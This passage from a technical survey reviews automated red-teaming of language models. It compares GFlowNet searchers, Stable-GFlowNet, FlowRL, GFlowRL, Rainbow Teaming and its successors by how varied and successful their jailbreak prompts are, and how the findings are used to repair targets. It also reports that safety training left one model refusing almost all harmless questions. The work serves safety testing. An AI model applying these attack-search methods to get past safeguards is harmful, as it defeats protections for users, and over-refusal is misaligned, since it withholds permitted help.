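Active Attacks requires permission to train the target. A developer has it, but an outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not. Such a tester could instead penalize earlier strategies in the reward, or search a small open model and hope that the results transfer. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that Active Attacks had found against the smallest target. The fine-tuned models withstood between 97% and 99% of attacks. When GFlowNet prompts were used for the fine-tuning, eight of the nine withstood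 between 56% and 91%.

From the second round onward, the searcher attacks a model that the developer has no plan to release. A prompt that breaks the repaired model may not break the original, since fine-tuning can create new faults as well as remove old ones. Most of the prompts found do seem to work on both. Against the original targets, 88.75% of the final searcher's prompts succeeded, compared with 96.55% for the plain GFlowNet. But the final searcher imitates prompts from every round, so the success rate for prompts found in later rounds could be lower than this average.

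Wallace and colleagues have more direct evidence about late training, though from a searcher that is never reset. Later versions of the searcher were generally better than early ones at attacking both old and new versions of the target. This is plausible if repairs mostly make the target harder to break, because an attack that works on a harder version should usually work on an easier one. Developers can check each prompt found late in training by running it against the original model, which requires generating a few replies per prompt.

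The number of prompts of each kind in the final collection is also a poor measure of how common that kind was among the original target's failures. Each round has its own ideal distribution, and the collection mixes prompts from all five rounds. An exploit that the target learned to refuse after the first round may be rare in the collection but common among the original failures.

Repeated training on refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. One prompt that Active Attacks found is an ordinary question about treating tetanus. The target answered it sensibly, but the classifier flagged the reply as specialized advice. Training on such a prompt teaches the target to refuse a reasonable medical question. Yun and colleagues found that the repaired Qwen model lost no more than 0.6 percentage points on any of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they did not test how often it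 refused harmless questions.

That omission matters when a method withstands nearly 100% of attacks, because a model that refuses everything would do equally well. Liu and colleagues tested an existing safety-training method, LLM-LAT, that eliminated almost all harmful replies from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. But the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless questions, down from 92.4%. In their own system, the searcher also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious and earns a reward when the target refuses one. The Llama model trained this way answered 94.8% of the same harmless questions.

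## More stable GFlowNet training

In theory, a GFlowNet doesn't need a changing target to keep its prompts varied, because at its exact optimum it generates every successful prompt some of the time. Kwon and colleagues therefore looked for faults in the training. They found that the partition function Z was poorly estimated and that the scorer gave gibberish moderate scores. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, changes the loss to address the first problem and the reward to address the second.

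### What a wrong Z does

Trajectory balance uses the loss (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))² with a learned Z. If Z is a tenth of the correct value, the loss on a prompt reaches zero only when the searcher produces that prompt ten times as often as it should. Because probabilities add up to one, training then raises the probability of the prompts in its batches at the expense of all the others. If most of the stored prompts are versions of one exploit, training makes that exploit even more common. For newly sampled prompts, the error averages out over many batches, but it adds a lot of noise to each one because a batch may hold only a dozen prompts.

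Learning Z can also take a long time. In a test on molecules, Kwon and colleagues had a GFlowNet choose ten pieces in a row from ten types, which gives 10¹⁰ sequences. Trajectory balance didn't converge when the estimate of Z started at 0, and began to converge only when it started at 10. (These are presumably values of log Z, since Z itself can't be zero.)

### Why gibberish wins

Gibberish outnumbers natural text so heavily that a searcher sampling exactly in proportion to reward would write almost nothing else, even if gibberish scored only 0.2 or 0.3 and a real attack scored close to 1. Raising the reward to the tenth power, as Lee and colleagues did, wouldn't change that. Kwon and colleagues describe a searcher that writes gibberish as stuck in a local optimum. But if the scorer gives most gibberish scores like these, writing gibberish is the true optimum, and a better loss would only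 lead the searcher there more reliably.

The usual way to remove gibberish is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under the reference model. But this also favors some natural prompts enormously over others, as with Lee and colleagues' three example prompts.

Stable-GFlowNet replaces this factor with a pass-or-fail test. The test averages the log-probabilities of the prompt's seven least likely tokens under the reference model. If the average is below a threshold of about −10, or roughly one chance in 22,000 per token, the prompt loses its reward. Otherwise it keeps its full reward, however improbable the prompt is as a whole.

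Averaging over several tokens leaves room for an unusual word. If one token has a log-probability of −18 and the next six have −6, the average is −7.7 and the prompt passes. A test of only the least likely token would reject it, and Kwon and colleagues found that such a test excluded proper nouns. A threshold on the log-probability of the whole prompt favors short prompts, because every extra word lowers the total. When the threshold for the seven-token filter was −20 or lower, almost everything passed and the search found no successful prompts.

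### Removing Z from the loss

The optimum π(x) = R(x)/Z contains Z, but the ratio between two prompts does not:

π(x₁)/π(x₂) = R(x₁)/R(x₂).

Kwon and colleagues turn this into a loss by taking logarithms and squaring the difference between the two sides:

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

If f(x) stands for log π(x) − log R(x), the loss is simply (f(x₁) − f(x₂))². When the searcher draws both prompts independently, the average loss is

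E[f²] − 2E[f]E[f] + E[f²] = 2(E[f²] − E[f]²) = 2 Var(f).

The variance of f is zero only if f equals a constant c for every prompt the searcher can write. Then π(x) = eᶜR(x), and because the probabilities add up to one, eᶜ must equal 1/Z. The pairwise loss therefore has the same optimum as trajectory balance, and the program never has to estimate Z.

This result assumes that the searcher gives every prompt a nonzero probability. Language models do, but the probability can be too small to matter. In the earlier example with four groups of inputs, suppose the searcher gives each of the 110 most harmful inputs a probability of 10⁻¹² and samples the rest correctly. The average pairwise loss is then about 10⁻⁷, so training would change almost nothing. Removing Z makes the updates steadier but doesn't help the searcher find a failure mode it has never sampled.

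Stable-GFlowNet therefore still trains partly on stored prompts, which make up four of the twelve prompts in each batch. The store accepts only prompts with a log reward above −2.5 and a similarity to other stored prompts below 0.4. Kwon and colleagues took this rule from the earlier GFlowNet method. It keeps some of the training data varied regardless of the objective.

The pairwise loss is also not entirely new. Averaged over all pairs in a batch, it equals twice the batch variance of f. Bartoldson and colleagues had already used this variance to train red-teaming searchers in 2025, citing 2020 work on statistical inference. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge several ways to avoid learning Z, and they tested two others, which replace log Z with a value based on the batch's mean or median.

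### Ignoring small differences in reward

Scores are noisy, and comparing two prompts combines the errors in both scores. The noise mask skips every pair whose log rewards differ by 0.5 or less, i.e. pairs where the larger reward is at most about 1.65 times the smaller.

The searcher can still learn the right probabilities for prompts that the mask never compares directly. Suppose two prompts have a reward of 1.0 and a third has 0.1. The mask skips the comparison between the first two, but each must become ten times as likely as the third, so the two become equally likely. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimum stays the same as long as a chain of unmasked pairs connects every prompt to every other. With the threshold at 1.0, the highest value they recommend, the mask removed at most 30% of the pairs and every batch stayed connected. At 7.0 the connections broke, and the searcher found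 far fewer kinds of attack, although its success rate hardly changed.

The mask relies on measured rewards, so it filters out noise imperfectly. When two prompts are equally good, it keeps exactly the comparisons where chance has made their measured rewards differ most.

### Results from 1,024 prompts

For the main comparison, Kwon and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the searcher, its instruction-tuned version as the target, and Llama Guard 3 as the scorer. Each method generated 1,024 prompts, and each prompt's score was the average over five replies. Unique attacks are clusters of successful prompts, so their number depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a cluster. The table gives averages over three trials.

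| Method | Unique attacks | Success rate | Use of this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 91.7% | Training |
| PPO with curiosity | 4 | 36.8% | Training |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | Training |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | Search without training |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | Neither |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | Training |

Jailbreak-R1 is an eight-billion-parameter searcher that its developers trained with GRPO against eight other models. Kwon and colleagues used the published version because retraining it would have cost too much, so its low success rate doesn't show how well the method could do if retrained for this target. Rainbow Teaming uses a fixed language model to rewrite prompts, rather than training a searcher, and keeps the best ones for each combination of topic and style.

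Rainbow Teaming's success rate is doubtful. Another table in the paper lists only 38 successes among the method's 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, and sorts them into 33 clusters, the same number as in the main comparison. The lower rate is also closer to the 2.3% success rate found when a second classifier, ShieldGemma, judged the prompts.

The number of unique attacks found in a fixed number of prompts depends on both how varied the prompts are and how often they succeed. Jailbreak-R1 had few successes, but almost all were different from one another. In one trial, 79 successes formed 78 clusters, and with more attempts it would probably have found many more unique attacks. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts were less varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.48 compared with 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1, though most of Jailbreak-R1's prompts failed. Stable-GFlowNet's advantage over the earlier GFlowNet is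 much clearer. The earlier GFlowNet had an average distance of 0.33 and used only about 78 different words in 1,024 prompts, while Stable-GFlowNet used about 1,500.

Stable-GFlowNet also did better in cross-attack tests, in which Kwon and colleagues trained the target to resist one method's prompts and then attacked it with another's. Against a target trained on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded. Against a target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's attacks did. Against a target trained on Jailbreak-R1's prompts, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 56% of the time and the earlier GFlowNet 20%. Against one trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, the rates were 83% and 64%.

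### How much came from the new loss?

In a summary for ICML, Kwon and colleagues write that earlier searchers were narrow because their training was unstable. Their ablation, which changes the loss and the reward separately, suggests that the reward was at least as responsible. The table gives the number of unique attacks.

| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score alone | 0 | 0 |
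| Harm score times reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Harm score with a threshold on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Harm score with the seven-token filter | 67 | 108 |
| Seven-token filter and noise mask | not possible | 121 |

With the harm score alone, neither loss produced a successful attack, as one would expect if gibberish dominates the optimum. With the old loss, replacing the reference probability with the fluency filter raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108. If the loss is changed first, the pairwise loss adds only 6 attacks and the filter then adds 88. In either order, changing the reward accounts for more of the improvement than changing the loss.

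With the old loss, most of the benefit came from replacing a sliding penalty with a threshold. The crude threshold on total log-probability yielded 65 unique attacks, nearly as many as the 67 from the seven-token filter. Lee and colleagues had applied a similar threshold, but only after the search, when choosing which prompts to imitate. Kwon and colleagues' version of the earlier GFlowNet seems to leave out this imitation stage, so the headline comparison of 134 with 18 is with a weaker form of that method.

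The gain from avoiding a learned Z appears real. The versions based on the batch mean, the batch median and pairs found 106, 110 and 108 unique attacks, well above the 67 found with a learned Z. The mean and pairwise versions should behave almost identically, because their gradients differ only by a constant factor. Yet their success rates were 91.4% and 82.9%, which suggests how much results vary by chance. The noise mask's gain from 108 to 121 is also uncertain. The complete method averaged 134 in the main comparison but found only 107 in the trial that Kwon and colleagues used to compare clustering methods.

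In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) kept Lee and colleagues' original design, including the imitation stage, but used newer models, with Qwen3-1.7B as the searcher and Gemma-3-4B as the target. The GFlowNet and imitation stages together raised the success rate from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between prompts from 0.62 to 0.54. The original design can therefore still improve both success and variety, although Ozcam and colleagues consider the prompts too similar.

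### Other targets and other scorers

Kwon and colleagues also tried the prompts on four models they hadn't used in the search. Their table labels all the success rates as percentages, but the figures for Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B must be fractions. For example, it lists 78 unique attacks on gpt-oss-20B at a rate of 0.09, but 0.09% of 1,024 prompts would be less than one success. The table below uses the corrected units and gives the number of unique attacks, with the success rate in parentheses.

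| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 24 (3%) | 30 (3%) | 4 (under 1%) | 78 (9%) |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 3 (11%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (3%) | 6 (31%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 31 (3%) | 31 (4%) | 15 (2%) | 69 (8%) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 31 (3%) | 46 (5%) | 16 (2%) | 32 (3%) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 35 (15%) | 52 (15%) | 37 (18%) | 90 (51%) |

Stable-GFlowNet found the most unique attacks on every model, but often by a small margin. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it found 90, while few-shot prompting of an untrained model found 78. The spread between trials was 24, so this difference could be due to chance. The advantage of training a searcher against one target is thus much smaller when the target changes. The success rates also varied widely between trials. On Llama, Stable-GFlowNet averaged 15% with a spread of 17 points, and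 the earlier GFlowNet averaged 32% with a spread of 32 points.

A search that exploits one classifier's mistakes should do much worse when a different classifier scores the results. ShieldGemma classified 93.6% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts as successful, in about 107 clusters. Few of the findings can therefore be errors specific to Llama Guard, though the two classifiers might share some mistakes.

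The choice of scorer during training can still change what a searcher finds. Ozcam and colleagues trained searchers in English and Turkish with each of two scorers, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. In Turkish, Llama Guard led to more successful but less varied prompts than Qwen3Guard. In English, it had the opposite effect on both measures. A comparison of search methods made with one scorer may therefore not hold for another.

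### FlowRL and a separate Z for every question

In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the searcher always receives the same instruction, so there is only one Z to learn. When a model answers many different questions, each question has its own Z. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, met this problem when they adapted trajectory balance to math and programming. A small neural network reads the model's internal representation of a question and predicts log Z for it. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the loss is

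(log Z(x) + (1/|y|) log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)) − βr(x, y))²,

where x is the question and q the reference model. The reward r measures how an answer compares with others to the same question. In this formula a larger β means a stronger preference for reward, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 15. They also reweight answers that an older version of the model wrote. Without these weights, average accuracy on six math benchmarks fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

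Dividing by the length keeps answers of up to 8,000 tokens from causing huge updates, but it changes the optimum. If all answers have the same length L, setting the loss to zero gives

π(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) exp(Lβr(x, y)).

For answers of 1,000 tokens, the effective β is 15,000 instead of 15. An ideal model would then almost never give a wrong answer, and its right answers would keep roughly the proportions they had under the reference model. This is close to the filtered model that KL-penalized RL approaches when its penalty is weak, so there is little reason to expect more variety from FlowRL's optimum than from RL.

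FlowRL nevertheless did better than PPO and GRPO in practice. With a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the math benchmarks was 48.4% for FlowRL, 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. The differences were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, where FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. FlowRL also scored higher than both on three programming benchmarks. When a language model rated the variety of the math solutions, FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's.

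### GFlowRL

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL's Z network does more harm than good. The network starts from random values and has only a few hundred training steps to learn, while the language model starts out well trained. In FlowRL's published training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, whereas GRPO's never exceeded about 6. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's math accuracy rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. But the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 44.7%, so the network seems to have learned something useful at the larger size.

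GFlowRL estimates log Z from the answers the model has just written to the same question. For each answer, it computes the value of log Z that would make the loss zero, then uses the average as a constant. This is essentially the batch mean that Kwon and colleagues tested. GFlowRL also uses clipping, which limits how much an unusual answer can change the model.

With the smaller model, GFlowRL averaged 40.9% on the math benchmarks. Without clipping it averaged only 37.0%, compared with 35.6% for FlowRL, so most of the improvement over FlowRL depended on clipping, not just on the new estimate of Z. Liu and colleagues also report that training on the variance within each batch raised accuracy only from 23.0% to 25.3%. In its simplest form, that loss has the same gradient as one that holds the batch mean constant, so details such as the length division and the weights probably matter as much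 as how the loss handles Z.

For red-teaming, Liu and colleagues built on SEMA, a system that trains a searcher to attack over several turns of conversation. They used harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and tested against three targets. FlowRL failed to converge and produced no usable searcher. The searcher trained with GFlowRL succeeded in 82.5% of attacks on AdvBench and 79.5% on HarmBench, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the original SEMA. HarmBench is the more informative test because the training requests came from AdvBench. The gain on HarmBench is about 21 more successes in 477 attempts.

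These figures measure how many requests the searcher can get past a target's safeguards, even if it uses the same tactic every time. Liu and colleagues measured diversity only for math solutions, where a language model rated GFlowRL at 3.9 out of 5 and FlowRL at 2.6. The red-teaming results therefore show that a batch estimate of Z can make training stable enough to work, but not that it makes attacks more varied.

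### Searching where the loss is high

Even with a stable loss, training still needs a source of prompts from undiscovered failure modes. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil et al., 2026) trains a second GFlowNet for this purpose. Its reward is the ordinary reward plus a multiple of the first GFlowNet's loss, which steers it toward objects to which the first assigns the wrong probability. The first GFlowNet then trains on a mixture of samples from both.

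Kwon and colleagues cite Malek and colleagues to support their claim that a poor estimate of Z causes collapse, but Malek and colleagues mainly blame insufficient exploration. Their example is a chain of 100 positions with high rewards only at its two ends. At each position the learner either stops or moves on. It soon learns to stop at the first reward, which makes the second even harder to reach. Ordinary training took about 190,000 attempts to find the second reward.

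In another test, the learner had to write balanced sequences of brackets. At length 48, the new method, which uses a helper, found about 7,550 different valid sequences in 16,000 samples, compared with 54 for ordinary training and 35 for training with a helper that sought novelty. But at length 24, ordinary training found about 15,300 and the new method 7,770. The other tests involved grids, networks of causes and effects, and messenger RNA, but no language models.

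Red-teaming would be harder for such a helper. A searcher gives a random string of tokens an extremely low probability, so the loss is very large if the scorer gives that string 0.25. The helper would then quickly start producing gibberish. It would also keep returning to prompts with unpredictable scores, because their loss never settles at zero. A fluency filter might prevent the first problem, and averaging over more replies would reduce the second.

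## Archives of varied failures in Rainbow Teaming and its successors

In quality-diversity search, the developer lists in advance the kinds of failure the searcher should find, whereas a GFlowNet or a novelty reward leaves them unspecified. Rainbow Teaming and most of its successors build on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm by Mouret and Clune.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

When the candidates are robots sorted by height and weight, the score might be speed, and each cell of the grid covers one range of heights and one range of weights. The algorithm takes these steps:

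1. It generates some random candidates, measures their features and scores, and puts each one in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy, or mutation, of the candidate stored there.
3. It measures the copy's features and score to find out which cell the copy belongs in.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score. Otherwise it discards the copy.
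5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the computing budget runs out.

The stored candidates form the archive. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a slow robot stays in the archive if no faster one has the same height and weight. The goal for each cell stays fixed during the search, whereas a novelty reward changes.

Mouret and Clune note that some cells may stay empty, either because no candidate with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. In red-teaming, an empty cell therefore doesn't show that the target is safe there.

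Searching all the cells together can also improve the solutions found for each one. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns in an eight-pixel image and sorted them by two features of their wiring. In 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. The ancestors of the stored networks had often occupied distant parts of the grid, so a good solution for one cell can descend from a solution for another.

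### How an archive differs from reward-proportional sampling

Suppose a target model has failures in two risk categories, fraud and privacy, and attackers can use two styles, role play and slang. All inputs outside the table score zero.

| Cell | Number of inputs | Score of each | Share under reward-proportional sampling | Prompts in a full archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | 1,000 | 1.0 | 91.3% | 1 |
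| Fraud, slang | 100 | 0.9 | 8.2% | 1 |
| Privacy, role play | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Privacy, slang | 1 | 0.8 | 0.07% | 1 |

A searcher that samples exactly in proportion to reward generates the privacy prompt in slang about once in 1,370 attempts. In a full archive, it is one of four prompts. MAP-Elites still has to find that single input, but once it does, the thousand fraud prompts can't replace it. But the archive doesn't show that one failure has a thousand times as many inputs as another.

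An archive can also miss failures that a reward-proportional searcher would find. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs in the first cell work only because they are very long, and the developer didn't include length as a feature. A reward-proportional searcher would produce these long inputs about 4.6% of the time. The archive has no separate cell for them and keeps only one of the 1,000 inputs. A failure in a third risk category, such as medical advice, has no suitable cell.

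### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its main grid has 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Llama 2 70B is both the mutator, which rewrites prompts, and the judge, which compares the target's replies. It is not trained during the search.

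In each iteration, the program picks a stored prompt at random and a cell to improve, favoring cells whose current prompts score low. The mutator rewrites the prompt first to fit the cell's risk category and then to fit its style. If the new prompt is too similar to its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target replies to it, and the judge compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt several times, in both orders. The program keeps the prompt whose reply the judge finds more harmful in most of the comparisons.

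Unlike the original algorithm, Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before generating the candidate prompt. This avoids the need to sort prompts with an unreliable classifier and keeps the mutator from neglecting whole categories. But the search doesn't check whether the prompt fits the cell, so a cell labeled "slang" may hold a prompt that contains no slang.

The other change replaces a score with a comparison. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama Guard's score to decide which prompt to keep. The archive then did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had exploited Llama Guard's errors. Updates also became rare once the scores approached the maximum of 1, while the judge continued to find improvements.

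### Results and ablations

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the 100 stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures aren't comparable with the success rates of trained searchers, because they measure how many cells contain a working attack rather than how often an attempt works. The program writes prompts in batches, so the 100 stored prompts were selected from tens of thousands of attempts.

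Eliciting a particular behavior is also harder than succeeding in a broad category. Samvelyan and colleagues used the method to write 1,000 prompts for the 100 specific harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench, a public test set. At least one prompt succeeded for 41 of the behaviors according to Llama Guard, but for only 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier.

Two ablations support the idea that solutions for one cell help find solutions for others. In one, the program wrote new prompts from scratch instead of changing stored ones. In the other, it changed stored prompts but kept each one in its own cell. Both versions had lower success rates than the full method.

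Another ablation removed the test for similarity to the parent. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts shared many more phrases (SelfBLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79). The search had put nearly the same effective prompts into many cells. The grid alone therefore doesn't guarantee variety, and a full archive may contain far fewer distinct exploits than cells.

About half of the prompts transferred to other models, but the rate depended on which model the search had targeted. Prompts found against Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral, while prompts found against Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. (A prompt counted as successful if any of four replies was harmful.) A search against a weak target may thus reveal little about a stronger one.

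Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts to repair Llama 2-chat 7B. They built 15 archives, fine-tuned the model on the prompts from 12 of them paired with refusals, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of the test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. However, these prompts came from the same kind of search over the same categories, so they probably resembled the training prompts. A new search against the repaired model was a harder test, and it succeeded in 39% of the cells. The model's scores on a math test and a knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

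Meta used Rainbow Teaming on its Llama 3 models, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that it helped to evaluate and improve their safety.

### A fixed mutator and a fixed grid

One criticism of Rainbow Teaming is that its mutator, Llama 2 70B, doesn't learn from successful attacks. It can write only the kinds of attack it could already write from its instructions. A comparison in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) lists Rainbow Teaming as lacking both new attacks and a memory of past attacks.

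Another criticism, which Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge, is that people choose the grid's categories before the search starts, and the number of cells limits the number of prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) adds that keeping only one prompt per cell restricts variety. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a five-by-five grid of ways to fool models that grade mathematical reasoning, and notes that two attacks in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning and that whole families of attacks can lie outside the grid.

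Some successors keep the same general design but vary the mutations or enlarge the grid. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the mutator write as different people, including security experts and ordinary users, to broaden the range of strategies. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses a grid of 625 cells and six kinds of mutation, one of which combines two stored prompts. A finer grid preserves more differences between prompts, but only in the features chosen to define the grid.

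### Ruby Teaming's memory

*Ruby Teaming* (Han, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives the mutator a memory instead of training it. Each cell stores its last three successful mutations, along with a language model's comments on how well each one worked. The mutator receives these when it next writes for that cell.

The target was again Llama 2-chat 7B. The grid had 11 risk categories and 10 styles, and Mistral 7B served as mutator, judge and critic. Llama Guard 2 classified 74% of the stored prompts as successful, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming under the same conditions. That is 81 successes instead of 59 in 110 cells. Two categories, specialized advice and privacy, accounted for 13 of the 22 additional successes. Neither method found a successful prompt in one of the categories.

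Rainbow Teaming's 54% is far below the original 92%. Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to their mutator, which was a tenth the size of the original one. If they are right, the choice of mutator matters more than the memory does. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 65% with a memory of three entries, 62% with two and 49% with four. Part of this difference may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why a fourth entry should do so much harm.

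Han and colleagues also report a gain in diversity. Shannon's evenness index, which is 1 when all risk categories have equal numbers of successes, rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Simpson's index, which *ASPIRE* (2026) describes as the probability that two randomly drawn findings belong to different categories, rose from 0.87 to 0.90. But every category has ten cells, so an archive with a success in every cell would be perfectly even regardless of its prompts. These gains therefore largely reflect the higher success rate.

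### Several specialized searchers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed mutator with four trained searchers, all starting from GPT-2. Its grid combines 14 risk categories with 11 styles, for 154 cells. Each searcher covers a few styles across all the risk categories. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles based on which ones each searcher writes in most often.

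During training, a searcher receives instructions for one cell at a time. For a prompt x written for risk category c and style s, the reward is the average over the target's replies of

r(x, y) × p(c | x, y) × p(s | x),

where r is the harm score of reply y, and the other two factors are the probabilities that classifiers assign to the intended category and style. A harmful prompt that belongs in a different cell earns little, so this reward supplies the check that Rainbow Teaming omits. The program also keeps a separate store of past prompts for each cell, and a new prompt can displace only a lower-scoring one from the same cell.

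The searchers are trained as GFlowNets, which combines the two aims in the small grid above. If the program requests all four cells equally often, each gets a quarter of the prompts. The long prompts would make up 5% of the prompts in the first cell, instead of competing for a single place.

The next table shows the percentage of cells that each method covered and, in parentheses, the sum of every cell's best harm score. The highest possible sum is 154.

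| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32) | 66% (53) | 46% (60) |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% (46) | 82% (75) | 54% (65) |
| REINFORCE | 58% (64) | 58% (64) | 68% (81) |
| GFlowNet | 74% (80) | 75% (77) | 80% (101) |
| Fine-tuning with cell instructions, without RL | 75% (64) | 83% (66) | 82% (101) |
| Four specialized searchers | 96% (102) | 98% (94) | 98% (130) |

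A cell counts as covered even if its best prompt is harmless, so a search with 96% coverage may have found failures in fewer than 96% of the cells. On Llama, the specialized searchers covered more cells than the ordinary GFlowNet, and the average harmfulness score per covered cell was about 0.7 for both.

Much of the coverage seems to come from giving the model instructions for a particular cell. A model that had only learned to follow such instructions, without any reinforcement learning, covered at least as many cells as the ordinary GFlowNet on all three targets. The number of specialists mattered less. On Gemma, two specialists covered 96% of the cells, while four or eight covered 98%. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for one GFlowNet working alone with the same instructions and reward, which would show whether specialization is necessary.

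The low scores for Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming are hard to interpret because both started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained searchers first learned from prompts that another attack method had improved. The improved prompts alone covered 32% to 37% of the cells, compared with 11% to 13% for the raw ones.

Wang and colleagues used the same grid for training and testing, which favors the method that trained on it. When they had a different language model relabel the styles, their method kept its lead, with a total score of 96 on Llama compared with 72 for the GFlowNet. This makes it unlikely that the search methods merely exploited how one classifier labels slang or role play. But the relabeling used the same list of styles, and they left tests with other lists to future work. Relabeling the styles also does not correct errors in the harm score. One printed example has a score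 of 0.998, although the printed part of the reply is an ordinary plan for a children's workshop.

Specialization cut training time to about 48 hours, compared with 112 hours for REINFORCE or the ordinary GFlowNet, because the searchers can work in parallel.

### Evolving strategies instead of text

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) represents each candidate as a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the text, and a persona. Mutation changes one or more of these parts without using a language model, and a template turns the result into a prompt. Developers can therefore see immediately which strategy each successful attack used.

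The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled only 36 of them. A prompt's length probably depends mostly on its strategy and encoding, so many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill.

Mitra's system may not need MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune note that if a search can move directly from one cell to another, it can try them all. In Mitra's system, strategy and encoding are both parts of the candidate and features of the grid, and they have only 36 combinations. A full run tested about 900 candidates, enough to try each combination 25 times. Unlike a language model that rewrites text, a system built from a fixed list of strategies can't discover one that isn't on the list.

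The highest score was 0.8 on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the strategies that reached it were partly different. None of the six strategies scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When all cells have the same score, the scores can't be used to choose which candidates to develop. A judge that compares replies, like Rainbow Teaming's, might still have found differences.

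These scores come from a program that looks for phrases typical of refusals, and every attack carried the same vague placeholder request. A high score therefore means the target didn't refuse, not necessarily that it wrote anything harmful. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the program had misjudged about 12%.

### Species without a grid

Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that future systems could discover categories automatically. One approach is that of *PIPETTE*, in which a program builds a dictionary of attack strategies from successful attacks. Another is to group prompts by similarity, as biologists group organisms into species, and use the groups to help choose which prompts to develop further. Shelar and Desell (2026) tested four versions of this idea in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*.

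They measured similarity either by embedding distance or with a model that predicts whether one text implies another. They then formed species either by comparing each prompt with the best prompt in a species or by linking prompts in chains. With chains, two very different prompts can share a species if enough intermediate ones connect them.

These choices produced very different species from the same 3,139 prompts. Using embeddings and chains produced 167 species, with 1.7% of their members off topic. Using the implication model and chains produced 10 species, with 80.6% of their members off topic, and one species held 96% of all the grouped prompts. An archive without a grid therefore still depends on chosen features, because the similarity measure determines which failures count as different.

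Shelar and Desell then ran complete searches against Llama 3.1-8B, with 2,000 prompts per run and ten runs per version. The 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 in both versions with chains, 0.69 and 0.63 in the versions without chains, and 0.60 in a search without species. The results varied so much between runs that the advantage of chains could be due to chance. In every version, the best prompts became less varied during the search, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed this.

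More species didn't reliably mean a better or more varied search. The version with the implication model and chains typically ended with only two species, yet it tied for the highest median score. However, among results that scored above 0.9, its 70 ungrouped prompts covered seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt. The version with embeddings and chains had 21 species on 20 topics.

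## Investigator agents that elicit a specified behavior

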